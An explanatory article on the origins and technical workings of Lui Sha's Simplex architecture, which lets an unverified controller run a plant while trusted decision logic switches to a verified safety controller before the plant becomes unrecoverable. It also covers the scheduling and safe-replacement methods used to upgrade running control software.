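# The origins of Lui Sha's Simplex architecture for safe upgrades of control software

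## The upgrade problem and how Simplex began

Simplex is a software architecture for trying out new control software on a machine that is already in use. Two controllers run side by side. The complex controller is new or ambitious and may contain errors. The safety controller is simple, and its builders have checked it thoroughly. A piece of trusted code, the decision logic, lets the complex controller run the machine but switches to the safety controller before the machine reaches a state from which it cannot recover. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University and at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that the university runs for the US Department of Defense. Simplex is unrelated to the simplex method of linear programming.

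A car on cruise control illustrates most of the vocabulary. Control engineers call the car the plant, meaning the physical machine or process under control. The plant's state is the few numbers that describe it at any moment. For cruise control the speed may be enough, while a car that also had to keep to its lane would need position and heading too. If the driver chooses 100 km/h, that is the set point. The controller is the program that reads the speed from a sensor, compares it with the set point and adjusts the throttle, many times a second. Each adjustment depends on what the previous one did to the speed, and this loop is called feedback. Hills and headwinds also affect the car, but the controller can't change them. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, places such disturbances in the environment, separate from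 the plant.

Even a controller this small involves a compromise. Reacting strongly to each error in speed gets the car to 100 sooner, but if the controller reacts too strongly, the speed overshoots, swings back and may never settle. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) pointed out in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that different ways of making this compromise lead engineers to different control technologies. So a plant that runs acceptably today might run better under another controller, but installing it can cause problems.

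### Improvements that nobody dared install

The 1995 report, which the SEI published, opens with two stories from industry. Bruce Krogh, a control engineer at Carnegie Mellon, supplied them.

In one case, a research department had found a way to raise a product's yield and quality with a fairly minor change to the order of the processing steps and new set points for the key variables. It worked on a pilot plant, but the factory never adopted it. Several hundred lines of ladder logic, the diagram-like language of industrial controllers, ran the real process's valves, sensors and control loops across a network of small computers. The technician who had written that code had left the company, and the last attempt to change it had stopped the process completely and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager wanted no part of the improvement and persuaded management that it would not be cost-effective.

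The other story concerns a factory with controllers from five vendors, each with its own programming interface, data structures and communication protocol. An old machine failed, and the best replacement came from a sixth vendor. The new machine had a much shorter cycle time, better reliability and a more sophisticated control computer, but it needed custom interfaces to the equipment around it. Nobody could predict how it would affect the timing of the other equipment, so the only safe way to install it was to test it at length while the factory was idle. Integration cost several times the price of the machine and took several times longer than estimated.

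Sha and colleagues call these stories anecdotes. They name no company and give no survey or count to support their claim that the problem is pervasive. The first story is still useful to reason from, because the line manager was probably right to refuse. The code's only author was gone, and one change had already failed. Sha and colleagues think the conservatism of mission-critical computing is reasonable, but that it slowly damages productivity.

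They claim, without giving an example, that many military systems kept outdated computers and software because there was no good way to limit the risk of an upgrade. They raised the problem in 1995 because the United States was developing far fewer new systems after the Cold War, and new technology would increasingly have to go into old ones.

A year later the same three engineers revised the report for an aerospace conference as *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1996) and added an outside pressure to upgrade. Builders of dependable systems had begun to use commercial off-the-shelf parts to save money, and the vendors decide when to change those parts. The paper describes the dilemma this creates. The line manager could refuse an upgrade and carry on as before, but an owner who refuses the vendor's "new and improved" version gives up the main attraction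 of commercial parts, which is that the market keeps them modern. An owner who accepts it brings the vendor's bugs into a working system.

In both cases the installed system cannot tolerate a mistake in the new part. More testing makes a mistake less likely, but the old system's designers did not foresee the new technology, and the people who install it often did not integrate the original system. Sha and colleagues therefore assumed that some errors would get through, and looked for a structure in which those errors would do no harm.

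### Why a majority vote does not help

Engineers already had a standard way to make computer systems survive failures. They ran the same software on several computers and acted on whatever output the majority produced. This works well against hardware faults. If a memory chip fails in one of three machines and corrupts its output, the other two outvote it. The method doesn't protect against a mistake in the program, because every copy contains the same mistake and produces the same wrong answer when given the same inputs.

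Voting also gets in the way of improvement, a difficulty that Sha and colleagues named the upgrade paradox. Suppose an engineer installs a better program on one of the three computers. Whenever its output differs from that of the two old copies, they outvote it, so the plant behaves exactly as before. If the engineer installs it on two computers, the new program wins every vote, even when a bug makes its output wrong. More generally, with 2k + 1 computers, upgrading k or fewer never changes the outcome, while upgrading k + 1 or more lets the new program alone determine it. No number of upgrades provides both the benefit of the new program and protection from its bugs. A voter that tolerates small differences between outputs eases the paradox only for small improvements.

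Other researchers had tried to avoid shared mistakes by making the copies different. In N-version programming, which the Software Engineering Institute's *A Technical History of the SEI* calls the dominant approach before Simplex, separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote. In the recovery-block scheme, one program runs first, a test checks its result, and an alternative takes over if the test fails. Lehoczky, Sha and colleagues (1993), in *Real-Time Fault Tolerant Computer Systems*, a progress report to the US Navy's research office, dismissed both because they "do not protect against whole classes of errors such as specification or design errors". This is fair for specification errors, since every team working from a faulty specification can reproduce the fault, but too hasty for design errors, since the purpose of using several teams is to catch a design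 error made by one of them. The upgrade paradox is a better objection to N-version programming. If the programs vote by comparing outputs, the vote cannot distinguish a program that has become better than the rest from one that has gone wrong.

Sha and colleagues wanted a redundant group whose members could behave differently and still be used to check one another. They sorted redundancy into three kinds according to how much difference each allows. Replication allows none, because every member runs the same software. Functional redundancy allows different programs, but they must always give the same output for the same input. For example, two routines that solve a set of linear equations by different but mathematically equivalent methods are functionally redundant. Analytic redundancy allows the outputs to differ, as long as every member meets the same stated requirements.

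Their example is an airliner at high altitude. The pressurised cabin and the oxygen mask work in different ways, and the mask is less comfortable, but both supply enough oxygen to keep the passengers alive. They are therefore analytically redundant with respect to that requirement. The mask can be far simpler than the cabin's pressurisation system because it only has to meet the one requirement that matters in an emergency.

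The stated requirements for control software cover only what can be observed from outside, namely the data going into the controllers, the commands coming out, and the state of the plant. They don't specify how each program works internally, so an old controller and a radically new one can satisfy the same set. Some requirements concern safety and rule out states in which damage or injury occurs. Others concern performance, such as how quickly the plant responds and how closely it follows its set point. Two cruise controllers might take 8 and 15 seconds to bring a car up to speed. If neither ever lets it pass 110 km/h, they are analytically redundant with respect to that limit, though their throttle commands rarely match. In *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration*, an October 1998 paper from the SEI and Carnegie Mellon, Feiler and Li likewise allow the outputs to differ if their effect on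 the plant stays within the intended region of operation.

This resolves the paradox. One upgraded computer can control the plant while the others check the plant's behaviour against the requirements, a scheme that Sha and colleagues called model-based voting. An improvement no longer has to agree with the majority to take effect, but everything now depends on the list of requirements. Baby formula, another of the report's examples, is analytically redundant to mother's milk with respect to a model of an infant's basic nutritional needs, but the redundancy does not cover anything the model omits.

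### From fault tolerance to upgrades

Sha came to the problem from real-time scheduling, the study of how one processor can run many tasks and finish each on time. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign's *College of Engineering Biographical Data* (2020), in effect his own CV, puts that work first and calls Simplex the "next major invention". The work started from a rule that C. L. Liu and James Layland had analysed in 1973: give higher priority to tasks that run more often. If each of n independent tasks needs at most C units of processor time in every period of length T, and the fractions C/T add up to no more than n(2^(1/n) − 1), no task ever misses a deadline. The limit is about 83 per cent of the processor for two tasks and falls towards 69 per cent as the number of tasks grows. Tasks that exceed it can still meet their deadlines, and according to the Software Engineering Institute's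 history, practical control tasks can use more than 90 per cent. Sha, John Lehoczky and Ragunathan Rajkumar extended the theory to tasks that have to wait for one another, and published a well-known paper on this in 1990.

A faulty controller can compute a wrong command, but it can also get stuck in a loop and use up the processor, so that even a perfect backup never runs. Simplex can prevent this by giving the safety controller a higher priority than the complex controller, provided that calculations show the safety controller fits within the available processor time.

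The name was in use by 1991, when Sha, Lehoczky and Marc Bodson presented *The Simplex Architecture: Analytic Redundancy for Software Fault Tolerance* at a workshop on responsive computer systems in Nice. In October 1992 the three returned to the workshop series with P. Krupp and C. Nowacki to present a position paper on airborne radar. By then the Office of Naval Research was funding a project on analytic redundancy at Carnegie Mellon, with Lehoczky, Sha, Bodson and Rajkumar as principal investigators.

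Their report on the year from October 1992 to September 1993 describes a partly developed version of the idea. Lehoczky and colleagues begin by claiming that software now fails 9.4 times as often as hardware, but they give no source for the figure. Their remedy is to use simplicity "to control complexity", a phrase that Sha adapted for the title of a much-cited 2001 paper. The simple software performs only adequately, but its developers understand it and have tested it well. The complex software performs better but is unreliable. Merging the two would produce something less reliable than either, so the complex software runs the plant while the simple software checks it. The simple software takes over if the complex software misbehaves or the plant comes close to a state from which no action could recover it.

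Experiments had already changed the design. At first a single simple controller handled both normal operation and recovery. During the year the team split it into a safety controller, which only recovers the plant from unsafe states, and a reliable everyday controller with adequate performance. The decision logic had also caused trouble with one test plant, a ball on a beam in the university's electrical engineering department, which the controller had to manage by tilting the beam. Whether the ball was still recoverable depended nonlinearly on its velocity, so small measurement errors could badly distort the switching decision. The team added an observer, a routine that estimates a quantity instead of using the raw reading directly, and tuned it for the critical variables. After that the system could operate over a much larger range of states.

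The same group had also begun to put deliberately risky controllers in the complex role. They had built one on fuzzy logic, which uses graded rules such as "if the ball is rather far to the left", and planned another on a neural network. Engineers had kept fuzzy controllers out of critical, unstable plants because nobody could predict their behaviour over a wide range of conditions. Lehoczky and colleagues saw running such controllers as one of the best uses of their scheme, since it does not require anyone to fully understand the complex controller. This was still mostly a hope in 1993, because although the report states that the software survived extensive testing and lists public demonstrations in May and August, it gives no failure counts, and the group had yet to measure, as planned, what share of software errors the method catches.

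The radar half of the project went worse. Tracking software has to decide which new radar echo belongs to which aircraft. Several sophisticated methods had been proposed, but only those based on matching each track to its nearest echo were in service, because users feared bugs in the others. This seemed an ideal case for using a simple program to safeguard a complex one. The team worked with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor, on the tracking code of AWACS, the US airborne warning and control aircraft. MITRE found that modifying the code for experiments took far longer than expected, and planned to switch to a simulated system.

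The 1993 report is about surviving bugs, as the title of the Nice paper would suggest, and does not mention replacing software on a running plant. Yet by 1995 Sha and colleagues wrote that they had first developed the architecture for the safe online upgrade of feedback control and radar systems. The two accounts are compatible, since a guard against errors in the complex controller also protects against errors in its replacement, and the users who would not field better radar trackers had the same fear as the line manager. But the earlier documents suggest that fault tolerance came first and that upgrades became the main selling point later.

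Sha had collaborators on Simplex, including some from outside the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), where the institute's own history places the work's origin. Bodson, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the university, was first author of the paper that presented the work to control engineers at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in San Antonio in December 1993. Its seven authors included a graduate student, Jennifer Stephan, and two undergraduates, Mark Smith and Deborah Soh. Gagliardi joined for the 1995 report, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology helped fund, along with the Navy and the SEI.

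In 1998 Danbing Seto of the SEI took over the lead and wrote two papers with Sha, A. Chutinan and Krogh, who had supplied the factory stories and was now working on the mathematics of the solution. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998), presented at the American Control Conference in June, applied Simplex to the deposition of thin films from a plasma, a standard step in chip-making. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) followed in August and derived the rule that picks a controller in each sampling period.

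Sha left the SEI that summer for a professorship at the University of Illinois, but continued to consult for the institute until 2015. In December he presented his first Simplex paper from Illinois, *Dependable system upgrade*, in Madrid. Sha (1998) argued that for at least twenty years engineers had invented technologies much faster than anyone had adopted them, and proposed analytically redundant controllers as a way to upgrade real-time control software without stopping the plant.

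## How the decision logic knows when to switch

Two analytically redundant controllers protect the plant only if the safety controller takes over in time to recover it. The decision logic therefore checks many times a second whether the safety controller could still recover the plant if the complex controller stayed in control a little longer.

### One control cycle

In each cycle, the software reads the plant's state from the sensors and passes it to both controllers, and each computes a command. The decision logic tests the state, sends one of the two commands to the plant's motors or valves, and discards the other. The plant runs on that command until the next cycle.

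The complex controller must have no other route to the plant, because a faulty program could use it to bypass the test. In the 1995 design, Sha and colleagues allowed the controller to communicate only with other programs in its own module and with the trusted safety unit, which handled all outside communication.

Some checks concern the command. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) also switches if a command arrives late or has the wrong data type. Sha and colleagues suggested comparing the complex controller's command with that of a reference controller. The two commands normally differ, but far from the set point any reasonable controller pushes hard towards it, so a push the other way is suspicious. They made this check optional. A command can look sensible and still be wrong, so the main test has to be on the state.

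The 1995 report divides the plant's states into three classes for that test. In a mishap state, damage or injury occurs. Operational states are the ones the application needs to do its job. All other states are hazardous. In these, no damage or injury has occurred yet, but the application does not need the plant to be there.

The safety margin is the shortest distance between the operational states and a mishap, like a walker's distance from the edge of a cliff. For systems that move in steps, Sha and colleagues measure it as the smallest number of hazardous states between normal operation and the mishap. A child-proof medicine bottle has one such state, in which the cap is pushed down but not yet turned. Designers can give more weight to steps that are harder to take.

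A safety device activates when a system leaves its operational states. Too much current trips a circuit breaker, and skidding wheels trigger anti-lock brakes. Simplex switches to the safety controller in the same way. But the definition of the margin doesn't determine how wide it should be. That depends partly on speed, since one metre from a cliff is plenty for a walker but far too little for a cyclist riding quickly towards it.

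### Why the safety limit is too late

Foo makes the same point in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide presentation of Sha's 2001 paper of that name. If a car is heading for a wall, braking just before impact does not prevent the crash. The switch must happen before the plant exceeds a limit, and from a state where the safety controller can control the plant and keep it within its limits all the way back to the set point. These states make up the recoverable region.

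An invented plant with a single state variable, x, shows how much smaller this region can be than the set of safe states. The set point is 0, and the state changes at the rate

dx/dt = x + u,

where u is the controller's command. With no command, x drifts away from 0, and the further it has gone the faster it moves, like a pencil tipping over. The motor can only deliver a u between −1 and 1. The safety limit is |x| ≤ 2.

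Suppose x has reached 1.5, still within the safe limit of 2. The safety controller takes over and pushes back with full force, u = −1, but x keeps growing, initially at 0.5 per second, and passes 2 about 0.7 seconds later. At x = 1, full force exactly cancels the drift and the plant stands still. The safety controller can bring x back toward zero only if x is below 1. The same holds on the negative side, so the recoverable region is |x| < 1, half the width of the safe range.

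The switching line has to lie still further in because the decision logic checks the plant only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, and that in the worst case the complex controller pushes the wrong way at full force, u = 1, from one check to the next. Starting from x₀, the plant follows x(t) = (x₀ + 1)eᵗ − 1. For x to stay below 1 after 0.1 seconds, x₀ must be below 2e^(−0.1) − 1, which is about 0.81. If x is 0.81 or above at a check, the logic has to switch at once.

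In the 1995 terminology, the operational states of this plant end at 0.81 and the safety margin is about 1.19. Checking more often reduces the margin. The operational states extend to 0.98 with a check every 0.01 seconds, but only to 0.21 with a check every half second. With a check every 0.7 seconds, the complex controller could never safely run.

Yang, Islam and colleagues use a less pessimistic test in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. Their complex controller changes its command only once per period, so the logic can use the actual command instead of assuming the worst possible one. It lets the complex controller continue if the plant cannot break a limit during the coming period and is certain to be recoverable at the end of it. In the example plant, if x is 0.9 and the complex controller is already pushing back with u = −0.5, x will be about 0.94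 after 0.1 seconds, so the logic does not need to switch.

A short induction proves that this works. The plant starts in a recoverable state. At each check, either the next state will also be recoverable, or the safety controller takes over immediately, while the plant is still in a recoverable state. The proof depends on a correct model of the plant and working hardware, but not on what is inside the complex controller.

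### Finding the region for a real plant

A pendulum on a cart has four state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pendulum's angle and rate of turn. Its recoverable region is therefore harder to find than one like |x| < 1. Seto and Sha published a general method for finding such regions in 1999, in an SEI case study of the inverted pendulum. The method applies to plants that a linear model describes well, at least near the set point.

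Let x now stand for the whole list of state variables, measured from the set point. The safety controller is linear too: its command is u = Kx, where K is a fixed matrix of gains. Plant and safety controller together then obey dx/dt = Ax, with a fixed matrix A. Seto and Sha's method looks for a Lyapunov function, a number that behaves like energy and that the safety controller always drains away. It has the form

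V(x) = xᵀPx,

where ᵀ marks the transpose (the column of numbers laid out as a row) and P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the set point. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 fill an ellipsoid around the set point. Since V only ever falls under the safety controller, a state inside the ellipsoid cannot leave it.

The ellipsoid must also respect the safety limits, and each of these takes the form |aₖᵀx| ≤ 1. If the pendulum may lean by at most 0.3 radians, for instance, aₖ picks out the angle and divides it by 0.3. The motor's limit fits the same form, because the command depends on the state. With Q for the inverse of P, the designer solves this problem:

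- maximise log det Q,
- subject to AQ + QAᵀ being negative definite,
- and aₖᵀQaₖ ≤ 1 for every limit k.

The first line maximizes the ellipsoid's volume. That volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant of Q, and taking the logarithm gives a function with no false peaks where a computer could get stuck. The condition on A makes V fall along every path the plant can take under the safety controller. "Negative definite" is the matrix version of "less than zero". The last condition keeps the ellipsoid within the limits, since the largest value aₖᵀx reaches in it is the square root of aₖᵀQaₖ. Wang and colleagues, who credit this condition to Seto and Sha, state that the ellipsoid fits if and only if the condition holds for every limit.

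Engineers call such conditions linear matrix inequalities because the unknown Q appears in them only multiplied by known numbers and added up. Standard software solves them efficiently. Foo credits recent progress in this area for Sha's finding that engineers could design such recovery systematically.

The heavy computing happens before the plant starts. At run time the decision logic only computes xᵀPx (about twenty multiplications for the pendulum) and compares it with a threshold. Wang and colleagues' logic switches when the value reaches the threshold and is still rising. Code this short is easy to check, which matters because a bug in the decision logic would defeat the scheme.

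For the invented plant, the method also involves a trade-off between a large region and a quick recovery. Let the safety controller be u = −kx, so that dx/dt = (1 − k)x. The state shrinks only if k is greater than 1. The motor's limit requires |kx| ≤ 1, so the "ellipsoid" is the interval |x| ≤ 1/k. A gain of 2 gives a region of 0.5 on either side of zero, and a gain of 1.25 gives 0.8. Lowering k towards 1 brings this limit as close as desired to the true value of 1, but the plant then takes longer and longer to recover.

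### States that the ellipsoid leaves out

With k = 2, the method certifies no state beyond 0.5, but the real controller can recover the plant from farther out. At x = 0.9, the command exceeds the motor's limit, so the motor applies u = −1, which still brings the plant back to 0.5 in about 1.6 seconds. The linear analysis excludes this recovery because it covers only states where the motor can deliver the full command. An ellipsoid also can't fill the corners of a box-shaped set of limits. Both limitations make the logic switch unnecessarily, which sacrifices some of the complex controller's performance but doesn't endanger the plant.

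One remedy is to predict the plant's behavior while it runs. Reachability analysis computes bounds on all the states that a plant might pass through in a given time. If the bounds show that the safety controller would bring the plant into the ellipsoid without breaking a limit on the way, the present state is recoverable even though it lies outside the ellipsoid. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines this computation with the earlier methods. This more than doubled the region that the designers could verify for an inverted pendulum whose motor saturates. Reachability computations had been too slow for this use, but the 2016 version ran in real time on ARM processors and small Atmel microcontrollers.

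Calculating further ahead is harder because, as Yang and colleagues explain, the bounds have to be overestimates, and the excess builds up until they may include states that the plant could never reach. The amount of computation also tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Their method uses reachability only for the next decision period, and finds the recoverable region in advance with a barrier certificate. This is a function that is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at the starting states, and never increases as the plant moves, so the plant can't move from a starting state to an unsafe one.

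A barrier certificate can be used for a plant that never settles. One of Yang and colleagues' test cases is a water tank whose controller fills it, lets it leak and drains it in turn, so the level keeps moving within a range. A Lyapunov function that decreases towards a single set point does not suit such a plant. The software that searches for certificates sometimes returns wrong ones because of numerical error, so Yang and colleagues check each result with a second program, the theorem prover Z3.

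All these methods need equations for the plant, but chemical processes often have no precise model. Foo's slides suggest that engineers may have to map the recoverable region for these processes by experiment, in which case the guarantee is only as reliable as the experiments.

### When the plant or its limits change

An accurate model can become inaccurate if the plant changes. If damage to the cart's wheels increases their friction, the matrix A changes, and the safety controller may no longer keep the cart within the ellipsoid computed before the damage. The safety controller could then lose control of the cart even if it took over when the original calculation said it should.

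Wang and colleagues designed RSimplex to handle damage to the plant itself. A trusted monitor estimates how far the plant's motion departs from what the model predicts for the commands actually sent. Because the prediction uses those commands, a wrong command from the complex controller does not register as a departure. The logic switches if the departure exceeds what the healthy plant could produce, even when the state is well inside the ellipsoid. The safety controller then estimates the disturbance and cancels much of it, which keeps the damaged plant within a known distance of the ideal model's path. The designers shrink the switching region by that distance.

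They tested the monitor in 5,000 runs on a simulated aircraft, varying the starting state and the moment of damage. It detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of runs. However, the method requires the designer to know in advance how badly damage can disturb the plant, and the analysis excludes broken sensors and actuators, which would be among an engineer's first concerns in a damaged aircraft.

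The limits can also change, for example if an obstacle appears. In *Emergency-Brake Simplex*, Shen and Wang (2025) leave the safety controller as it is and move its set point. The ellipsoid moves with it, and the program looks for a position where the ellipsoid passes through the present state but stays within the new limits. In simulations, this was between a hundred and ten thousand times faster than redesigning the controller. Given 1.5 seconds, it succeeded in 49 per cent of cases and redesign in none, so in about half the cases the plant still had no verified way to stay within the new limits.

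### Handing control back

Once the safety controller has brought the plant back to a safe state, the complex controller can be given control again, since the problem may have been temporary. Switching back as soon as the state is inside the switching line works badly. Suppose the complex controller in the invented plant always pushes the wrong way. It receives control at x = 0.80 and drives the plant to 0.99 by the next check. The safety controller then needs almost three seconds at full force to bring the plant back below 0.81, where it hands over control, and the complex controller reverses that progress in another tenth of a second. The plant stays within its limit but never gets near its set point.

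Switching between two controllers can also make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable when it runs alone. A quantity that falls while one controller runs can rise while the other runs, and if it rises more in each turn than it falls in the next, the swings grow. A switching test that looks a full period ahead keeps the swings within the recoverable region, but a cruder test may not.

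The usual precaution is to set separate thresholds for switching to the safety controller and switching back. In the standard form of Simplex that Shen and Wang describe, the safety controller takes over at the border of the region and returns control only when the state is well inside. Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad (2025), in *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems*, blend the two controllers' commands smoothly instead of switching between them. They also compute the ellipsoid and the backup control law together, allowing for bounded disturbances.

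Waiting until the plant is well inside makes the speed of recovery matter more. In Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, the designer sets a deadline for it. The complex controller, which may be a learned one, works in a preferred region within the safe one. When the state leaves that region, a backup controller has to return it within the deadline. The deadline becomes a condition on V, which must fall by at least a fraction

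α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/n)

in every sampling period. Here R is the distance from the set point to the farthest safe state, r the distance to the nearest edge of the preferred region, and n the number of periods allowed. To get from 0.8 to 0.2 in ten periods, V has to fall by 24 per cent each time. The formula treats V as if it measured plain distance, which is exact only when the ellipsoid is a sphere. In a long, thin one, V can be small while the state is still far out, so a designer would be wise to allow some extra time.

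Adhikary and Dey add this condition to the search for the largest ellipsoid and use the same search to choose the gains. They compute several backup controllers that run at different rates, so that the system can save processor time when the plant is in less danger. Each controller chosen runs for at least two periods. The method works only for linearised plants, and they tested it in simulation. For an inverted pendulum with 2.5 seconds to recover, they found usable controllers at eight sampling periods, from 20 to 240 milliseconds. With 2 seconds, they found usable controllers at three periods, none longer than 60 milliseconds. With 1 second, the ellipsoids were too small to be useful.

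## Replacing a controller while the system runs

The switching rule protects the plant from a bad controller, but engineers still need a way to install the new controller while the machine is running. In one of the SEI's laboratory set-ups, a motor received a new command every 20 milliseconds to keep a pendulum upright, so the pendulum would fall if an engineer stopped the program to load a new version. The design in the 1995 report therefore divides the software into parts that engineers can replace one at a time while the rest keeps running.

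### The parts of a Simplex system

The basic part is the replacement unit, which consists of one or more processes (running programs) and a standard template for communicating with other units. *Designing for evolvability* (Gagliardi, Rajkumar and Sha, 1996) describes a working version built on a publisher/subscriber system, in which a program publishes its data under a label and other programs subscribe to the label without knowing which program supplies it. A new controller can therefore start supplying commands without any change to the programs that receive them.

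Sha and colleagues group the units into subsystem modules, one for each largely independent part of a plant, such as a workcell in a factory. The application units in a module do the control work, and the complex controller is one of them. A module management unit starts and stops processes, carries out upgrades and handles software faults. The module may also have a safety unit, which contains the safety controller. Fail-safe equipment, which does no damage when it fails, does not need one. This might include a conveyor belt that stops when its controller crashes, but not a balanced pendulum.

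Because management is separate from control, engineers can change how closely they monitor a controller without rewriting it. They can run a new controller with safety checks and detailed monitoring, which slow it down, then remove some of them as they gain confidence in it.

The safety unit handles all of its module's outside communication, not just commands to the plant, because other messages can also cause damage. If a faulty controller could tell the next workcell that its gripper was out of the way when it was not, the next cell's robot might hit the gripper, and the first cell's safety unit could not prevent it. Sha and colleagues therefore treat control of all outside communication as necessary for the safety unit to hold an application unit in a safe state.

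### From the old unit to the new one

A replacement has four stages:

1. The management software creates the new unit while the old one continues to control the plant.
2. The new unit receives live data and starts computing commands. The software monitors these commands but does not use them.
3. The software waits for the new unit's output to settle.
4. The software turns off the old unit's output and turns on the new unit's. It can then remove the old unit.

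The new unit needs time to settle because many controllers rely on information from earlier cycles. For example, a controller may estimate a cart's speed from a series of position readings. If it took over with no earlier readings, its first few commands could jerk the cart. The new unit can copy this information from the old one or build it up from sensor readings. Copying is quicker, but a radically different controller may be able to use little of the old one's data.

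Some sound controllers never settle in stage 3. Many industrial controllers add up past errors to remove a small but lasting one. Suppose the old cruise controller holds a car at 99 km/h when the driver has chosen 100. A new controller of this kind, running alongside it, keeps adding the missing 1 km/h and computes an ever larger throttle command, because none of its commands reach the engine. In 1998, Feiler and Li addressed this by allowing a controller to run in the background only if it does not assume that its output affects the plant and keeps no internal record that depends on that output.

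A settled output also does not prove that the new controller works, because the old controller is still driving the plant and nobody has yet seen how the plant responds to the new one. That test begins only after stage 4, with the decision logic ready to switch to the safety controller. Mugarza Inchausti later proposed a similar trial period in Cetratus, a framework for patching safety-critical software without downtime. Cetratus runs and monitors the new version in quarantine, and the update goes ahead only after an auditor approves it.

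Sometimes engineers have to replace several units at once, for instance when a new sensor program reports positions in millimetres and only the new controller expects millimetres. Simplex does this in two phases. It first waits until all the new units have settled, then switches all of them on and all the old ones off together. It deletes the old units only after the whole switch has succeeded, so if any part fails, it automatically returns to them and abandons the replacement.

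Computers on a network can switch to new units together only as precisely as their clocks agree. If two clocks differ by 3 milliseconds, an old unit and a new one may run at the same time for that long.

A fault may also appear long after the switch. The systems that Feiler and Li described kept three variants of a controller: a safety variant, a baseline variant and an upgrade. If the upgrade failed but the plant stayed within its safety region, the software could return to the baseline and keep most of the performance. If the plant left the region, only the safety variant was acceptable.

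### Protecting memory and processor time

A new program can do harm even if every command it computes is correct. It might overwrite the safety controller's gains in memory, causing a carefully checked controller to give bad commands. Simplex guards against this by running programs in separate address spaces. An address space is the memory that the operating system lets a process use, and the hardware blocks writes outside it.

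The new program can also use too much processor time. Sha and colleagues offer two defences. The first is to have the operating system count the processor time each application unit uses and compare it with a budget. This needs support from the operating system, and the counting itself takes some time. The second is to give the safety unit a higher priority than every application unit. This works on any operating system with fixed priorities, but it protects only the safety unit. A new controller stuck in a loop could still keep the other application units from running, which a budget could prevent.

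Gagliardi and colleagues implemented their protected modules on a Simplex test system and concluded that the protection could be guaranteed only if the operating system enforced resource reservations and communication rights. Otherwise, much depends on the new program working correctly. For instance, a program allowed to raise its own priority could raise it above the safety unit's.

### Making room for both controllers

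Even correct programs can overload the processor during a replacement, because the safety unit, the old controller and the new one must all run at the same time. Several years before the Simplex report, Sha, Rajkumar and colleagues studied how to add and delete tasks on a running system without missing deadlines (*Mode Change Protocols for Priority-Driven Preemptive Scheduling*, 1988). They pointed out that engineers can modify real-time software freely as long as its processor use stays within certain limits.

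These limits come from rate-monotonic scheduling, a rule analysed by Liu and Layland that gives higher priority to tasks that run more often. The SEI tutorial *Guaranteeing Real-Time Performance Using Rate Monotonic Analysis* (Obenza, 1994) divides the time a task takes to finish into execution (the task's own work), preemption (waiting for higher-priority tasks) and blocking (waiting for lower-priority tasks).

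Blocking happens when a high-priority task needs shared data that a low-priority task has locked. The wait is short if the low-priority task can finish with the data without interruption. But a medium-priority task may interrupt it, and then the high-priority task has to wait for both, possibly for a very long time. Priority inheritance solves this by letting the low-priority task run at the high priority until it releases the lock. Simplex requires an operating system that supports priority inheritance or a related method, the priority ceiling protocol.

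Blocking adds one term to Liu and Layland's test. Number the tasks from the highest priority to the lowest, and let Bᵢ be the longest time for which lower-priority tasks can block task i. With Cᵢ and Tᵢ again standing for a task's processor time and period, every task finishes before its next period begins if, for each i from 1 to n,

C₁/T₁ + … + Cᵢ/Tᵢ + Bᵢ/Tᵢ ≤ i(2^(1/i) − 1).

The following task set is illustrative, with times in milliseconds. The blocking comes from a communication service that all three tasks use.

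| Task | C | T | B | Left side | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety unit | 4 | 20 | 2 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Old controller | 10 | 40 | 2 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.83 |
| New controller | 15 | 50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

All three tasks pass, so the replacement can go ahead. The tasks use 45 per cent of the processor before the replacement, 75 per cent while both controllers run, and 50 per cent after the old controller is removed.

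If the new controller needed 20 milliseconds instead of 15, its sum would be 0.85, over the limit. The controller might still meet its deadline, because the limit allows for the worst possible combination of periods. Obenza gives a more exact test, which follows a task from the worst possible start, when all the tasks become ready at once. In this case, the new controller runs for 20 milliseconds and waits 8 milliseconds for two runs of the safety unit and 10 milliseconds for one run of the old controller. It finishes after 38 milliseconds, well before its deadline at 50.

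The rate-monotonic rule can conflict with giving the safety unit the highest priority. If the new controller ran every 10 milliseconds, the rule would rank it above the safety unit. Engineers can still give the safety unit the highest priority and count its 4 milliseconds as blocking when they test whether the new controller will meet its deadlines.

The calculation also assumes that tasks release their locks on time. A new controller that hung while holding a lock could block the safety unit indefinitely, even if the controller had a lower priority. It is therefore safer to let only trusted code hold locks that the safety unit needs.

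### New computers and operating systems

On a single computer, all these protections depend on the processor and the operating system. If a new version of the operating system crashes, the safety unit stops too. Sha and colleagues expected some new commercial components to contain bugs, so they also needed a way to try out new hardware and system software.

For this they used model-based voting on three computers. Under their Simple Leadership Protocol, one computer is the leader and controls the plant, while the other two are voters and check the plant's behaviour. If a majority of the voters find a violation, they remove the leader and one of them takes its place. A majority of two voters is both, so one faulty voter cannot remove a good leader.

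Engineers can install a new processor or operating system on one computer and make that computer the leader. The two old computers can remove it if the plant misbehaves.

Once a violation becomes detectable, the voters remove the bad leader within twice the longest sampling period in the group. If the longest period is 20 milliseconds, they take at most 40 milliseconds. The computers may sample at different rates, and synchronising them would not shorten the worst case. One of the two periods is needed because a voter may have sampled the plant just before the violation and have to wait for its next turn. The other presumably allows for the vote and the change of leader.

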